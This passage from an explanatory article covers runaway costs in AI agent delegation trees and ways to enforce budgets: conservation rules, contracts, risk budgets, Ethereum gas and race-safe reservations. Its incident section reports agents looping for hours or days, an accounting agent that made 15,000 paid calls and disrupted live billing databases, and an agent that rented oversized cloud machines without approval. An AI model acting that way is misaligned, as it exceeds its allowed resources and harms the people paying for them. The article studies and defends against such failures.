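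The logs are direct evidence that sessions kept restarting, but the user's explanation is an inference. The user also miscalculated the rate, since 76 starts in 29.3 hours is one every 23 minutes, not every 5.5 minutes.

The user asked OpenAI whether Codex has a way to stop a session after thousands of calls without a result. Such a rule would suit this failure better than a cap on subagents. An ordinary turn limit would help only if the count carried over after each restart. Logging out did not end the work, because the sessions resumed when the user logged back in and reopened them.

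This case also shows that token counts can be a misleading measure of spending. The user first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, then withdrew that description because 97.9% of them were cheaper, repeated text from a cache. The same caution applies to the 826-task run, where the local counters for just 104 of the tasks totaled about 147.9 billion tokens.

### The eleven-day conversation between agents

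The agent loop that reportedly cost $47,000 is the least well documented of the large losses. In the story, agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone stopped them. No published incident report or invoice appears to support it, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

The story is plausible, because two agents with conflicting rules can keep exchanging messages indefinitely without starting any new agents. Limits on depth or on the number of subagents would therefore not end the exchange, but a limit on messages between the two agents or a tree-wide spending cap would. The reported loss averages about $4,300 a day, so checking the bill every morning could have prevented most of it.

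### The accounting agent

An agent at a large financial company was assigned to resolve discrepancies in the accounting ledger. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, too fast for daily checks to help.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that found a corrupted empty value in a ledger and called a formatting tool to handle the record. The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction, making more paid calls with each attempt. The agent also had permission to write to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

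The account mentions no subagents. Churchill uses the word "recursive" for the agent's loop of repeated reasoning, not for delegation. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four per second, so some probably ran in parallel or went to services other than a language model.

The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company that draws on its own investigations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered that report for a security news site, and Churchill's version relies on the same material, so the three publications amount to one source. It is stronger than the source for the Codex run because Mandiant investigates incidents professionally, but the company involved is unnamed and outsiders cannot check the figures.

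The agent lacked a hard ceiling on spending and a rule to stop after an error it could not fix. An alert would have been a weak substitute because the agent was spending over $800 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in responding would have cost more than $8,000. Churchill recommends that software check the budget and call rate before every paid action and refuse any action that would exceed either limit.

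### An agent that rented computers

Limits on model use do not cover everything an agent can buy. In May 2026, an operator asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist network for practising network engineering. In *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, Cross (2026) reports that the agent rented five large machines from Amazon's cloud service, each with 48 processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill for 24 hours was $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations to cover the cost.

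The agent in this case chose machines that were far too large, and it could rent them without a cost ceiling or anyone's approval. Neither delegation nor a loop seems to have caused the loss. A token budget would not have helped, because the money went to cloud services. The five machines may not explain the whole bill, because it works out at about $54 per machine per hour, far more than machines of that size usually cost.

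### A $1.3 million bill that was intended

The largest bill among these cases came from deliberate use. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 Codex agents at once on the project for 30 days. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, they made 7.6 million requests, used 603 billion tokens and cost $1,305,088.81.

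OpenAI paid the bill and treated the spending as research into how people develop software when token costs do not constrain them. Steinberger's team of three used the agents to review code changes, look for security vulnerabilities, remove duplicate bug reports and write fixes. Much of the cost came from Fast Mode, a setting that uses credits more quickly. Steinberger says the month would have cost about $300,000 without it. He considers the return "pretty high", which is hard to verify, but both he and OpenAI had accepted the cost.

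High spending is also becoming common inside AI companies. In the article about the 826 tasks, Cross reports that by mid-August 2026 the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were spending more than $7,000 a day on tokens at standard prices. At that rate, a researcher would spend $78,000 in about eleven days.

Steinberger's bill also gives a rough check on the estimate for the 826 tasks. At his average price per token, the 147.9 billion tokens counted for 104 of those tasks would cost about $320,000, four times the estimate for the entire run. This does not prove the estimate wrong, because the models and settings differed and the share of cached text may have too, but it shows that token counts are a poor guide to actual cost.

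Spending rates vary even more than the totals. This table gives the average rate in each case and how long the work would have run before a $500 cap stopped it, assuming steady spending.

| Case | Total | Duration | Average per hour | Time to reach $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code compaction loop | $235 | 4 days | $2.45 | Not reached |
| Clarification loop | $47,000 | 11 days | $178 | 2 hours 49 minutes |
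| Rented computers | $6,531 | 24 hours | $272 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Steinberger's agents | $1,305,089 | 30 days | $1,813 | 17 minutes |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | Over $50,000 | Under 36 seconds |

The accounting agent spent more in an hour than Steinberger's 100 agents did in an average day. A $500 cap would have prevented about 99% of its loss, but it would also have stopped Steinberger's agents after 17 minutes of work that he wanted done. It would not have helped the Claude Code user, who lost less than $250.

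## Dividing a budget between a parent and its subagents

A spending cap on a whole delegation tree leaves open how much each agent in it may use. Suppose a root agent has 100,000 tokens for the tree with a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, which contains 85 agents. There are three ways to handle the budget:

- Copy it. Every agent gets its own limit of 100,000 tokens, so the tree can spend 8.5 million.
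- Split it. The root keeps 20,000 tokens and gives each of its four children 20,000. The total stays at 100,000.
- Pool it. All 85 agents draw on one account of 100,000 tokens.

Any fixed per-agent limit, such as the token limits in Strands Agents, has the same effect as copying the budget. Anthropic's spending cap is a pool shared by the whole tree of agents.

Splitting keeps the total down, but the shares shrink quickly. This is what happens if every parent in the tree keeps a fifth of its budget and divides the rest equally among four children:

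| Layer | Agents | Budget of each | Kept for its own work | Total kept in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 4,000 | 800 | 12,800 |
| 3 | 64 | 800 | 800 | 51,200 |

The last column adds up to 100,000 tokens, but an agent in the bottom layer has only 800, or about 600 words, for its instructions, everything it reads and its answer. The budget is too small for this tree. If an agent needs at least 10,000 tokens to do anything useful, 100,000 tokens is enough for at most ten agents, and this tree has 85.

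A pool has no such tiny shares, but it guarantees no agent any tokens. One subagent stuck in a loop can use all the tokens before its siblings finish, and the root may have none left to write the answer. With the split, a looping child of the root can waste at most 20,000 tokens.

### The conservation rule

A split keeps the whole tree within budget if every parent follows one rule: its own spending plus the budgets of its children may not exceed its own budget. If B is the agent's budget, c is what it spends itself, and B₁ to B_k are its children's budgets, then

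c + B₁ + … + B_k ≤ B.

It follows that no agent and its descendants can together spend more than that agent's budget. The proof is by induction, starting at the bottom of the tree:

1. An agent without children spends only c, and the rule requires c ≤ B. The claim therefore holds for it.
2. Now take a parent and assume the claim holds for each of its children. The first child and its descendants spend at most B₁, the second child and its descendants at most B₂, and so on. The parent and all its descendants therefore spend at most c + B₁ + … + B_k, which the rule limits to B.
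3. Repeating step 2 for each layer leads up to the root, so the whole tree spends at most the root's budget.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves this for CODE-AGENT, a system of agents that write and test software. Each budget has six parts, and the rule must hold for each part separately. A program checks the planned tree before the first model call and rejects any plan that allocates more than a budget allows.

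The paper illustrates the rule with an orchestrator and three subagents. The last row here is the orchestrator's budget minus the subagents' combined budgets.

| | Iterations | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
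| Left over | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The orchestrator has 340,000 tokens left but no iterations. Because each iteration is one model call, it could not use those tokens under the rule. The example works if the orchestrator is ordinary software, but a parent that is also a model has to reserve some of each budgeted resource for itself.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, that every search of the code ends within a fixed depth, and that an agent chooses from a finite number of actions at each step. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because the number of tokens a model call uses is known only after the call ends.

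The timing of the budget check also matters. CODE-AGENT's published algorithm checks before each step whether the agent has used up its budget, but not whether the next step will fit. If an agent has made 14 of its 15 permitted calls and the model issues four more at once, the program runs all four and then records 18, so step 1 of the proof fails for that agent.

Such overshoots add up across a tree. Talluri and colleagues take 6,000 tokens as the most a step can use. If each of the 85 agents went over by almost that much, the tree would exceed its 100,000 tokens by almost 510,000. To prevent this, the harness can start a step only if the remaining budget covers the most tokens that step could use.

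When costs vary at random, the guarantee covers only the average. Talluri and colleagues add a limit on the chance of a large overrun. If expected spending is within budget, the probability of exceeding the budget by t tokens or more is at most

exp(−2t² / (nM²)),

where n is the maximum number of steps and M the maximum tokens per step. For an agent with 100,000 tokens and 50 steps of up to 6,000 each, the chance of spending double is at most about 1 in 67,000. But the same formula puts the chance of going over by 10% at no more than 89%, which is little comfort to someone with a strict budget.

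Retries could also break the budget bound. CODE-AGENT can retry a task twice after a timeout or certain errors. The paper states that retries draw on the parent's budget and so cannot break the bound, but the algorithm that runs a subagent opens a new budget tracker each time, and the check before launch appears to count each child only once. A child with a budget of 20,000 tokens could then use 60,000 over three runs, and four such children could use 240,000.

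A separate tracker for the whole group limits the overrun, because it blocks new tasks once the group has used up its budget. But if the group has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens, the tracker can still let a retry start with a fresh allowance of 20,000, bringing the total to as much as 115,000. The proof would cover retries if each one received only what the failed run had left, or if the parent had to take the retry's allowance from its own budget, as it would for a new child.

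The paper's tests provide little evidence about these problems. CODE-AGENT completed all five test pipelines, including two with a deliberate timeout or error. But the pipelines used about 6,000 tokens each on average, less than the smallest preset budget for a single agent, so the limits probably had little effect.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, make the budget one part of a written agreement for each task. A contract has seven parts. For a subagent that searches newspapers for the bridge's opening date, they might be:

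| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The name of the bridge and the archive to search |
| Output | A list of sources, each with a date |
| Skills | Searching the web and reading pages |
| Resources | 20,000 tokens and six searches |
| Time | Ten minutes |
| Success criteria | Three sources that give an opening date |
| Termination conditions | A resource or the time runs out, someone cancels, or an error makes further work impossible |

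A contract starts as a draft, becomes active when work begins, and ends in one of four states. It is "fulfilled" if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, "violated" if the agent uses up a resource first, "expired" if the agent runs out of time, and "terminated" if someone cancels the contract from outside. An error that makes further work impossible also ends a contract, but none of the four states clearly fits that case.

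A contract can be fulfilled even if the agent delivers less than the requested amount. Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled once the weights of the criteria the agent has met add up to a threshold. Suppose finding an opening date has a weight of 0.5, agreement between two sources 0.3, and the full ten sources 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, two sources that agree on the date are enough. A user who needs all ten sources has to set the threshold to 1 or make the number of sources the only criterion.

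A parent can issue contracts to its own subagents as long as their budgets fit within its own. At the start, the parent sets aside a reserve in a shared pool, and when a subagent finishes, its unused budget goes back to that pool. If the reserve is 12,000 tokens and a subagent uses 9,000 of its 22,000, the pool grows to 25,000, and another subagent can have more tokens.

A finished child can return its unspent budget without breaking the conservation rule, provided the parent counts finished children at what they actually spent and running children at their full budgets. That total, plus the parent's own spending, must stay within the parent's budget.

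### What "zero violations" means

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 50 research topics. Three agents worked on each topic in sequence. A researcher gathered material, an analyser looked for patterns and a reporter wrote up the results. In one condition, each agent had a contract, their combined budget was at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make no more than six web searches. The other condition had no limits.

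The paper reports zero conservation violations in the 50 runs with contracts. But in one of those runs, the software halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000.

Ye and Tan found zero budget violations even though one agent exceeded its limit by 40%, because the violations they counted concern the budgets handed out, which never added up to more than the total. The software checks this sum before it issues a contract, so the result shows that the check works, not that agents stayed within their limits.

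That run may still have stayed below 100,000 tokens overall if the other two agents used few. The paper's conservation law applies to consumption, so it would be more useful to compare the tokens the agents actually used with the total budget. The overrun of 16,000 tokens would also have slightly exceeded the reserve of 10% to 15% of the budget that Ye and Tan recommend.

The quality scores varied much less with contracts (standard deviation 1.75) than without them (9.07). Most of that difference came from one very bad run without contracts. When Ye and Tan excluded it, the variance without contracts was only 1.4 times the variance with them, which is weak evidence of a general effect.

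### Ceilings and balances

A ceiling is the most that one agent may use, while a balance is an amount that goes down as agents use it. If a parent gives two children a ceiling of $10 each, they can spend $20 between them, but if they share a balance of $10, they can spend only $10 in total.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a security system gives each agent six ceilings, which can stay the same or decrease with each delegation but never rise. They cover:

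- the depth of delegation
- the total damage that the agent's actions could cause, called the blast radius
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data it may use
- the combination of actions from different domains
- the cost of computation

Muruaga proves that the blast radius available to an agent never grows from one agent in a delegation chain to the next. Each child inherits a record of what its parent has already used, and by default the child's ceiling is 0.7 times the parent's.

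The proof follows a single chain, so it does not limit what siblings can do together. Suppose a developer applies the same factor to money, and a parent with a $100 ceiling has spent $30. Each child gets a $70 ceiling and inherits the $30 already spent, so it can spend $40 more. That is less than the $70 the parent has left, as the proof requires. But two children can spend $80 between them, bringing the total to $110, and four can bring it to $190. A gateway that added up all the children's spending would prevent this, but the theorem does not require one.

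Some of the six limits work well as ceilings. Reading a confidential file does not use up an agent's permission to read others, so two children can safely have the same sensitivity limit. Depth is similar, because a long branch does not make its neighbour deeper. Money and irreversible effects accumulate across branches, so a tree-wide limit on them has to be tracked as a remaining balance.

### A budget for the probability of harm

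The same accounting can apply to risk. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) considers trees in which some agents request irreversible actions, such as releasing software or sending out data. The root starts with a risk budget, for example a 5% chance that anything in the tree causes a catastrophe. Before each irreversible action, a separate program estimates the highest chance of catastrophe the action could carry and deducts it from the budget, or refuses the action if too little remains.

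The method works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Five actions with a 1% risk each therefore have a combined risk of at most 5%, even if they are likely to fail together. A parent can also pass parts of its risk budget to its children. As with tokens, the parent's own deductions plus the amounts it hands over may not exceed what it has.

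The bound depends on the risk estimates, which may be right on average but wrong for the actions an agent selects. Wang gives an example in which half of the proposed actions are harmless and half have twice the average risk. Suppose the average is 1%. If a parent passes on only the risky half, each action has a 2% chance of causing harm. At the estimated 1% each, five of them would use up the 5% budget, but their combined risk could be almost 10%. The estimate therefore has to account for why the parent chose that action.

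Wang also argues that risk should count against the budget when an agent acts, not when its parent starts it. A subagent that can do no harm inside a sealed test environment uses computing power but adds no risk. In a simulation, a parent with a risk budget of 5% generated several candidate solutions and carried out the one that looked best. Reserving 1% for each candidate from the start limited the parent to five candidates. When only the chosen candidate counted against the budget, the best number was 14, and the average result was 5.75% better. The simulation used random numbers instead of language models, so 14 is not a recommendation for real agents.

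Tokens differ from risk because a subagent starts using them as soon as it runs. A parent can still wait to see results before committing a large share of them to a subagent.

Wang's rule for retries is stricter than CODE-AGENT's. Once an action has reached the outside world, the amount deducted for it is not returned to the budget, and a second attempt needs a new estimate and a new deduction.

### How Ethereum passes a budget down

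Ethereum, a blockchain network that runs small programs for its users, already divides budgets in this way. Every operation uses "gas", which the user pays for. One program can call another, which can call a third, and they all share the gas the user supplied.

A call can pass on at most 63/64 of the remaining gas. *EIP-1930* (Sandford, 2019) explains that a program with 6.4 million gas left has to keep 100,000. It can use this to finish its work after the call returns.

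After n nested calls, at most (63/64)^n of the original gas is left to pass on. That fraction falls to one half after about 44 calls (n = ln 2 / ln(64/63)). The rule also limits depth, and Ethereum's *EIP-7686* puts the practical maximum at about 537 nested calls. Doubling the original gas would add only about 44 more.

Gas is a balance that calls draw down. A program calls others one at a time, and when a call succeeds, its unspent gas returns to the caller. The caller can pass only part of what is left to the next call, so successive calls cannot spend the same gas. Parallel subagents could spend the same budget twice unless the harness sets aside a share for each before they start.

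The best fraction depends on the size of the budget. MegaETH, another network, has much larger gas limits, so the 63/64 rule left enough gas deep in a chain of calls to allow the attack it was supposed to prevent. According to MegaETH's *Gas Forwarding*, the network lets a call pass on at most 98% of its gas, so at most about half remains after 34 nested calls.

For agents, keeping 1/64 of the budget would usually be too little. A parent that started with 100,000 tokens would have only about 1,560 for reading its subagents' reports and writing an answer, and four reports of 1,000 tokens each would exceed that. A parent should base its own share on the reports it expects rather than on a small fixed fraction.

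Sandford describes another problem that could affect agents. An Ethereum program may try to pass on 30,000 gas when it has less than that. Ethereum then passes on what it can, and the called program may run out and fail. The caller can continue with the little gas it kept and misinterpret the failure, for example as a sign that the called program lacks a feature it was checking for.

A subagent that runs out of tokens halfway through an archive could mislead its parent in the same way if it reports only that it found no sources. Sandford proposed that a call should fail at once if the caller cannot supply the full amount. Ethereum has not adopted this, but a harness could apply the idea by refusing to start a subagent with less than a minimum budget.

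Ethereum's developers are also preparing to combine a split with a pool. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) lets gas for storing new data come from a separate reservoir. A caller passes on the whole reservoir and gets back what remains, while the 63/64 rule still applies to ordinary gas. The upgrade containing this change is due on a test network on 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), but has no date yet for the main network. An agent harness could similarly let each parent keep some tokens for itself while the whole tree shares an allowance for paid searches.

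### Choosing the shares

None of these rules determines how large each child's share should be. Ye and Tan suggest three methods, each applied after the parent has set aside its reserve:

- Equal shares, if the parent knows nothing about the difficulty of the tasks. With 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 12,000, four subagents get 22,000 each.
- Proportional shares, if it can estimate the difficulty. If one task seems four times as hard as the easiest, another twice as hard and the other two equally easy, the shares are 44,000, 22,000, 11,000 and 11,000.
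- Negotiated shares, where the subagents ask for what they need and a coordinator decides.

Proportional shares suit tasks whose difficulty can be judged in advance. For a crafting game, for example, Gandhi and colleagues suggested a step budget based on how many levels of crafting an item needed. In the bridge search, however, the parent does not know which archive will be difficult until someone has looked.

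Ye and Tan recommend capping negotiated shares so that subagents do not ask for too much. Asking for too little may be more common, though. In the *BAGEN* experiments, models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, so a coordinator that grants every request may get more requests from the same subagents later.

Equal shares can waste much of the budget when tasks need different amounts. Suppose a parent has 80,000 tokens for searching four archives, and the searches turn out to need 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 50,000, which add up to exactly the budget. With fixed shares of 20,000, the first three searches finish and leave 30,000 tokens unused, while the fourth runs out before it finishes.

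Returning the unused tokens solves this only if the last subagent can continue where it stopped. It has used 20,000 tokens and needs 30,000 more, which is what its siblings returned. If the harness has to restart it, it needs 50,000, and the budget is 20,000 short. Pausing and resuming a subagent, which Claude Code can do, is therefore very useful when the parent cannot predict how many tokens each subagent will need.

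A simple pool would also complete all four searches, but a looping subagent could use up the tokens the others need. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a ceiling for each subagent. If the four agents share 80,000 tokens and none may use more than 50,000, the hard search can finish, and a looping agent still leaves 30,000 for the others. The ceilings add up to 200,000, but the pool still limits the total to 80,000. The harness must also prevent several agents from claiming the same tokens at once.

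Wang's paper contains a more formal method, which sets a minimum return for each unit of a shared budget. A parent adds subagents only while the next one is expected to meet that minimum. Wang applies this to risk and computing together, but a simpler example can use tokens alone. Suppose each subagent uses 20,000 tokens, and the parent expects the first to find six sources, the second three more and the third one more. If every 10,000 tokens should yield at least one source, each subagent has to find at least two, so the parent starts only two subagents. This method requires the parent to know roughly what each subagent will find, and it often doesn't.

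The parent can learn some of what each subagent needs by releasing the budget in stages. In the example with four archives, it could first give each subagent 5,000 tokens. One search would then be complete, and the other three would need 5,000, 10,000 and 45,000 more, which is exactly the 60,000 that remain. By then the subagents would have a better basis for their estimates, but they may still guess too low, so the parent should hold back part of the 60,000 until they report again.

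## Enforcing a budget when subagents spend at the same time

Subagents that share a budget can overspend it even if the harness checks the balance before every call. A model call can take half a minute, and the harness can record its exact cost only after the response arrives. Until then, the recorded balance is too high, and the harness may approve other calls that the budget can't cover.

### How two subagents spend the same dollar

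Suppose a tree has $1.00 left, and subagents A and B are each about to make a call that costs $0.80.

| Time | Event | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness checks the balance for A, finds enough and sends A's call | $1.00 |
| 2 seconds | The harness checks the balance for B, finds enough and sends B's call | $1.00 |
| 30 seconds | A's response arrives, and the harness subtracts $0.80 | $0.20 |
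| 35 seconds | B's response arrives, and the harness subtracts $0.80 | −$0.60 |

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on timing. If B had been ready half a minute later, the harness would have found only $0.20 and refused the call. It can also happen on a single processor. Many Python agents run in a single thread that switches to another subagent whenever one is waiting for a response, and that wait falls between checking the budget and subtracting the cost.

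The overshoot grows with the number of calls in progress. If the system allows a call whenever the balance at the time of the check covers it, n simultaneous calls costing at most m each can exceed the budget by up to (n − 1) × m. With 64 subagents each making one $0.80 call at the same time, the overshoot can reach $50.40.

Some developers know about the problem and accept it. liter-llm, a library for calling models, has a "hard" spending limit, but a comment in its source code describes the limit as "best-effort" because simultaneous requests can together exceed it.

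### Locks and reservations

A lock lets only one subagent at a time run a section of code. If A holds the lock from the check until the subtraction, B waits 30 seconds and then sees the true balance of $0.20. This is safe, but the subagents now take turns, so four 30-second calls take two minutes. Releasing the lock right after the check would let the calls overlap again, but it would also bring back the race, because B could check the balance before A subtracts the cost of its call.

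A reservation solves this by changing the balance before the call:

1. The harness estimates the most the call could cost, say $0.90.
2. It takes the lock, checks that the balance covers $0.90, subtracts that amount and releases the lock. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the response arrives, it replaces the $0.90 with the real cost of $0.80 and returns $0.10 to the balance.

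B's check now fails because only $0.10 is available. The harness holds the lock only for the arithmetic in step 2, so calls that fit within the budget can still run in parallel.

Total spending stays within the budget as long as no call costs more than its reservation. The harness accepts a new reservation only if past costs plus all open reservations, including the new one, stay at or below the budget. When a call finishes, its actual cost replaces its reservation, which cannot raise that sum.

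LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards model calls from many programs, now reserves budget by default. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the proxy cannot price a batch job in advance because the request only references a file of prompts. It releases the reservation after accepting the job and records the cost when the job finishes. Without a database, the proxy's budgets do not limit spending.

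### A budget that nobody can copy

The race also disappears if the parent gives each subagent its own share of the money, because the subagents no longer read a common balance. But the program might still spend the parent's full amount after handing part of it over, or give the same share to two subagents. Khan's library, described in *Token Budgets*, prevents both mistakes with affine types, a feature of the programming language Rust.

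The compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, uses a value's type to determine what the code may do with it. Numbers can normally be copied freely, so if a budget is just the number 100, a programmer can pass it to two subagents and each will have 100 to spend. A value with an affine type can be used at most once, so code that has passed such a budget to one subagent can't pass it to another.

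In Khan's library, every operation uses up the old budget and returns a new one:

| Operation | Budget used up | What the program gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 30 | 100 | A budget of 70 and a receipt for 30 |
| Split off 40 | 70 | Budgets of 30 and 40 |
| Merge | 30 and 40 | A budget of 70 |

The receipt lets the program reclaim the unused part of a reservation. After the split, the parent keeps the budget of 30 and moves the 40 to a subagent. If a later line tries to spend from the original 70, the compiler reports "use of moved value" and produces no program, so the developer finds the mistake before any agent has made a call.

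Khan chose affine types so that a subagent that fails early can drop its remaining budget, which loses some of the allowance but cannot cause overspending. A stricter "linear" type would not allow this, because it requires the program to use every budget exactly once.

The types protect the bookkeeping, but subtraction at run time still enforces the amount. Code with permission to create budgets can create a second one, so Khan limits that permission to a short list that developers can inspect.

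Most agent frameworks use Python, which has no affine types. A Python library can still subtract a child's allowance from its parent's while the program runs, as Sikaroudi (2026) describes in *Concordat*. An early version of that library accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 100 that gave a child −20 ended up with 120. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. A ban on copying budgets would not have caught the error, because the fault was in the arithmetic. Khan's library avoids it by storing budgets in a number type that cannot be negative.

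### Testing the race

Khan reproduced the race with three subagents that each called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same moment. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the harness estimated 31. The unsafe version checked a shared balance before the call and recorded the cost afterwards. Khan compared it with Python and Rust versions that each used a lock and reservations, and with a Rust version that split an affine budget three ways. Each row of the table covers 30 trials, with amounts in thousandths of a cent.

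| Version | Budget | Trials over budget | Calls made per trial | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, unsafe | 60 | 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rust, affine split | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, affine split | 100 | 0 | 3 | 69 |

The locked Rust version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

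A correctly locked Python program was as safe as the Rust ones, but affine types also protect against a developer forgetting the lock. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the unsafe program, and the compiler rejected all of them. One gave two subagents the same budget, one cloned the budget, and one reused the budget after a split.

The versions that stayed within budget made fewer calls than it allowed. A budget of 60 was enough for two calls, but the affine split made none because each share of 20 was below the estimate of 31. The locked versions made one call and refused the other two. If they had queued the second call until the first returned its unused 8, they would have had 37 left, enough to reserve for the second call.

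The 30 trials are best read as a demonstration, since Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time. The unsafe version overspends only if the budget is below 69, the total for three calls, so a developer who tests with a generous budget may never see the fault.

### Step counters and late checks

Some developers limit an agent's steps instead of its spending. Khan tested this on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, with a cap of 0.54 cents and ten runs for each combination of mechanism and model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents. The figures are average spending as a share of the cap.

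| Mechanism | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% |
| Cost check after each call | 116% | 168% |
| LiteLLM, before default reservations | 105% | 168% |
| Khan's library | 12% | 0% |

CrewAI's limit kept spending below the cap with one model but allowed spending of almost 14 times the cap with the other. In the runs with Claude, the agent completed its task before reaching the limit, so the limit never stopped a run.

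The two mechanisms that checked the cost after each call let one call exceed the cap and then refused the next. That call was large relative to the tiny cap used here, but the overshoot is usually a smaller share of a larger budget. For example, the documentation for a Docker agent tool shows a sample run that stopped after using $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget.

Khan's library scored 0% because it refused the first call, so the agent did nothing. A higher cap of 2 cents gives a fairer comparison. At that cap, with Claude Sonnet 4, the other five mechanisms overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. In a separate test at the same cap, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts also stayed within budget. The good result therefore comes from reserving money before the call, which works in any language.

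If a budget check counts a call's cost only after the call finishes, every running agent in a delegation tree can make one call that goes over the budget. With up to n calls running at once, each costing at most m, spending can exceed the cap by almost n × m. To keep spending within $5 with 20 subagents making 3-cent calls, a user should therefore set the cap at $4.40.

### What reservations cost

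The estimate has to cover the most expensive possible response, so most reservations are much too large. Khan's default method uses the number of bytes in the prompt as the token count, because a token contains at least one byte. For English text, this count is roughly four times too high. The method then adds the cost of the longest answer the call allows.

For Anthropic's models, Khan also doubles the estimate, partly because the provider can expand tool descriptions after receiving a request. In the worst case Khan observed, the estimate before doubling was too low by a factor of 1.88, so doubling it leaves little margin.

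The default reserves four to six times the actual cost, according to Khan's summary. Across 5,190 calls the average was 6.2 times but the median only 2.5, so some reservations must have been enormous. Khan tested two tighter methods:

| Method | Reservation compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.5 times (median) | Negligible |
| Estimate that adapts to earlier calls | 2.1 times (median) | Negligible |
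| Asking the provider to count the tokens | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Large reservations mainly reduce how many subagents can work at once. If each call costs 10 cents but the harness reserves 60 cents for it, a $5 budget covers 8 simultaneous calls instead of 50. The harness releases the unused money after each call, so the tree can still make many more calls in total.

Near the end of the budget, though, the harness blocks calls that the remaining money would have covered. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave one agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the harness blocked the other 18. A call cost about 0.18 cents on average but needed a reservation of roughly 1 cent, slightly more than was left.

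In a second test, four subagents shared 5 cents and together spent 4. The harness served them in order of arrival, so one made 11 calls and another only 2.

Before v1.84.0, LiteLLM reserved all the money left in the budget for a request with no output limit, which could block every other subagent until that request finished. It now limits the reservation for each request. In v1.101.0rc1, the proxy refuses a request based on its full worst-case cost estimate only if the operator has turned on a stricter setting. By default, a request near the cap can run with a smaller reservation, so spending can exceed the cap.

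### What can still break the limit

Reasoning models write intermediate reasoning that the user pays for but does not see. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and warns that the usual output limit may not cover it. The reservation can then be too small, and the proof that spending stays within budget no longer applies. Setting a separate reasoning limit with the provider can fix this. If that limit is 1,024 tokens at $15 per million, the harness has to add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

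The harness also depends on the provider to report token use correctly, because it uses that report to decide how much money to return to the balance. Khan simulated a provider that underreported token use, running 1,000 sessions per condition with a cap of 2 cents.

| Reported use | Sessions over budget | Average overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0% |
| Half the real amount | 666 | 14% |
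| A fifth of the real amount | 1,000 | 138% |

When the harness checked its records against the actual bill after every third call, average overspending in the last case fell from 138% to 23%. The harness could also ignore the reports and never return unused money, but then the agents would run out of budget much sooner.

The harness needs accurate usage data to enforce a budget, but four fault reports about Pydantic AI describe missing or incorrect data. The harness also needs correct prices. If a provider raises its prices during a run, every reservation based on the old prices may be too low.

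### Enforcing the limit in the program, in a proxy or at the provider

A limit can cover the whole tree only if the software enforcing it can tell which calls belong to that tree.

| Place | Which calls share a limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own program | Those that use the same budget object | Agents in other programs, and code that calls the provider directly |
| A proxy | Those with the same access key or session label | Calls that avoid the proxy or have a different label |
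| The provider's account limit | Those from the same organisation or project | Which tree made each call |
| A session run by the provider | Those of all agents in the session | Money spent outside the provider's platform |

The program tracks which agent started which, so it can give each branch its own budget and block a call before sending it. But Khan's affine budget works only within one running program. If subagents run on several machines, they need a shared service to track the remaining budget.

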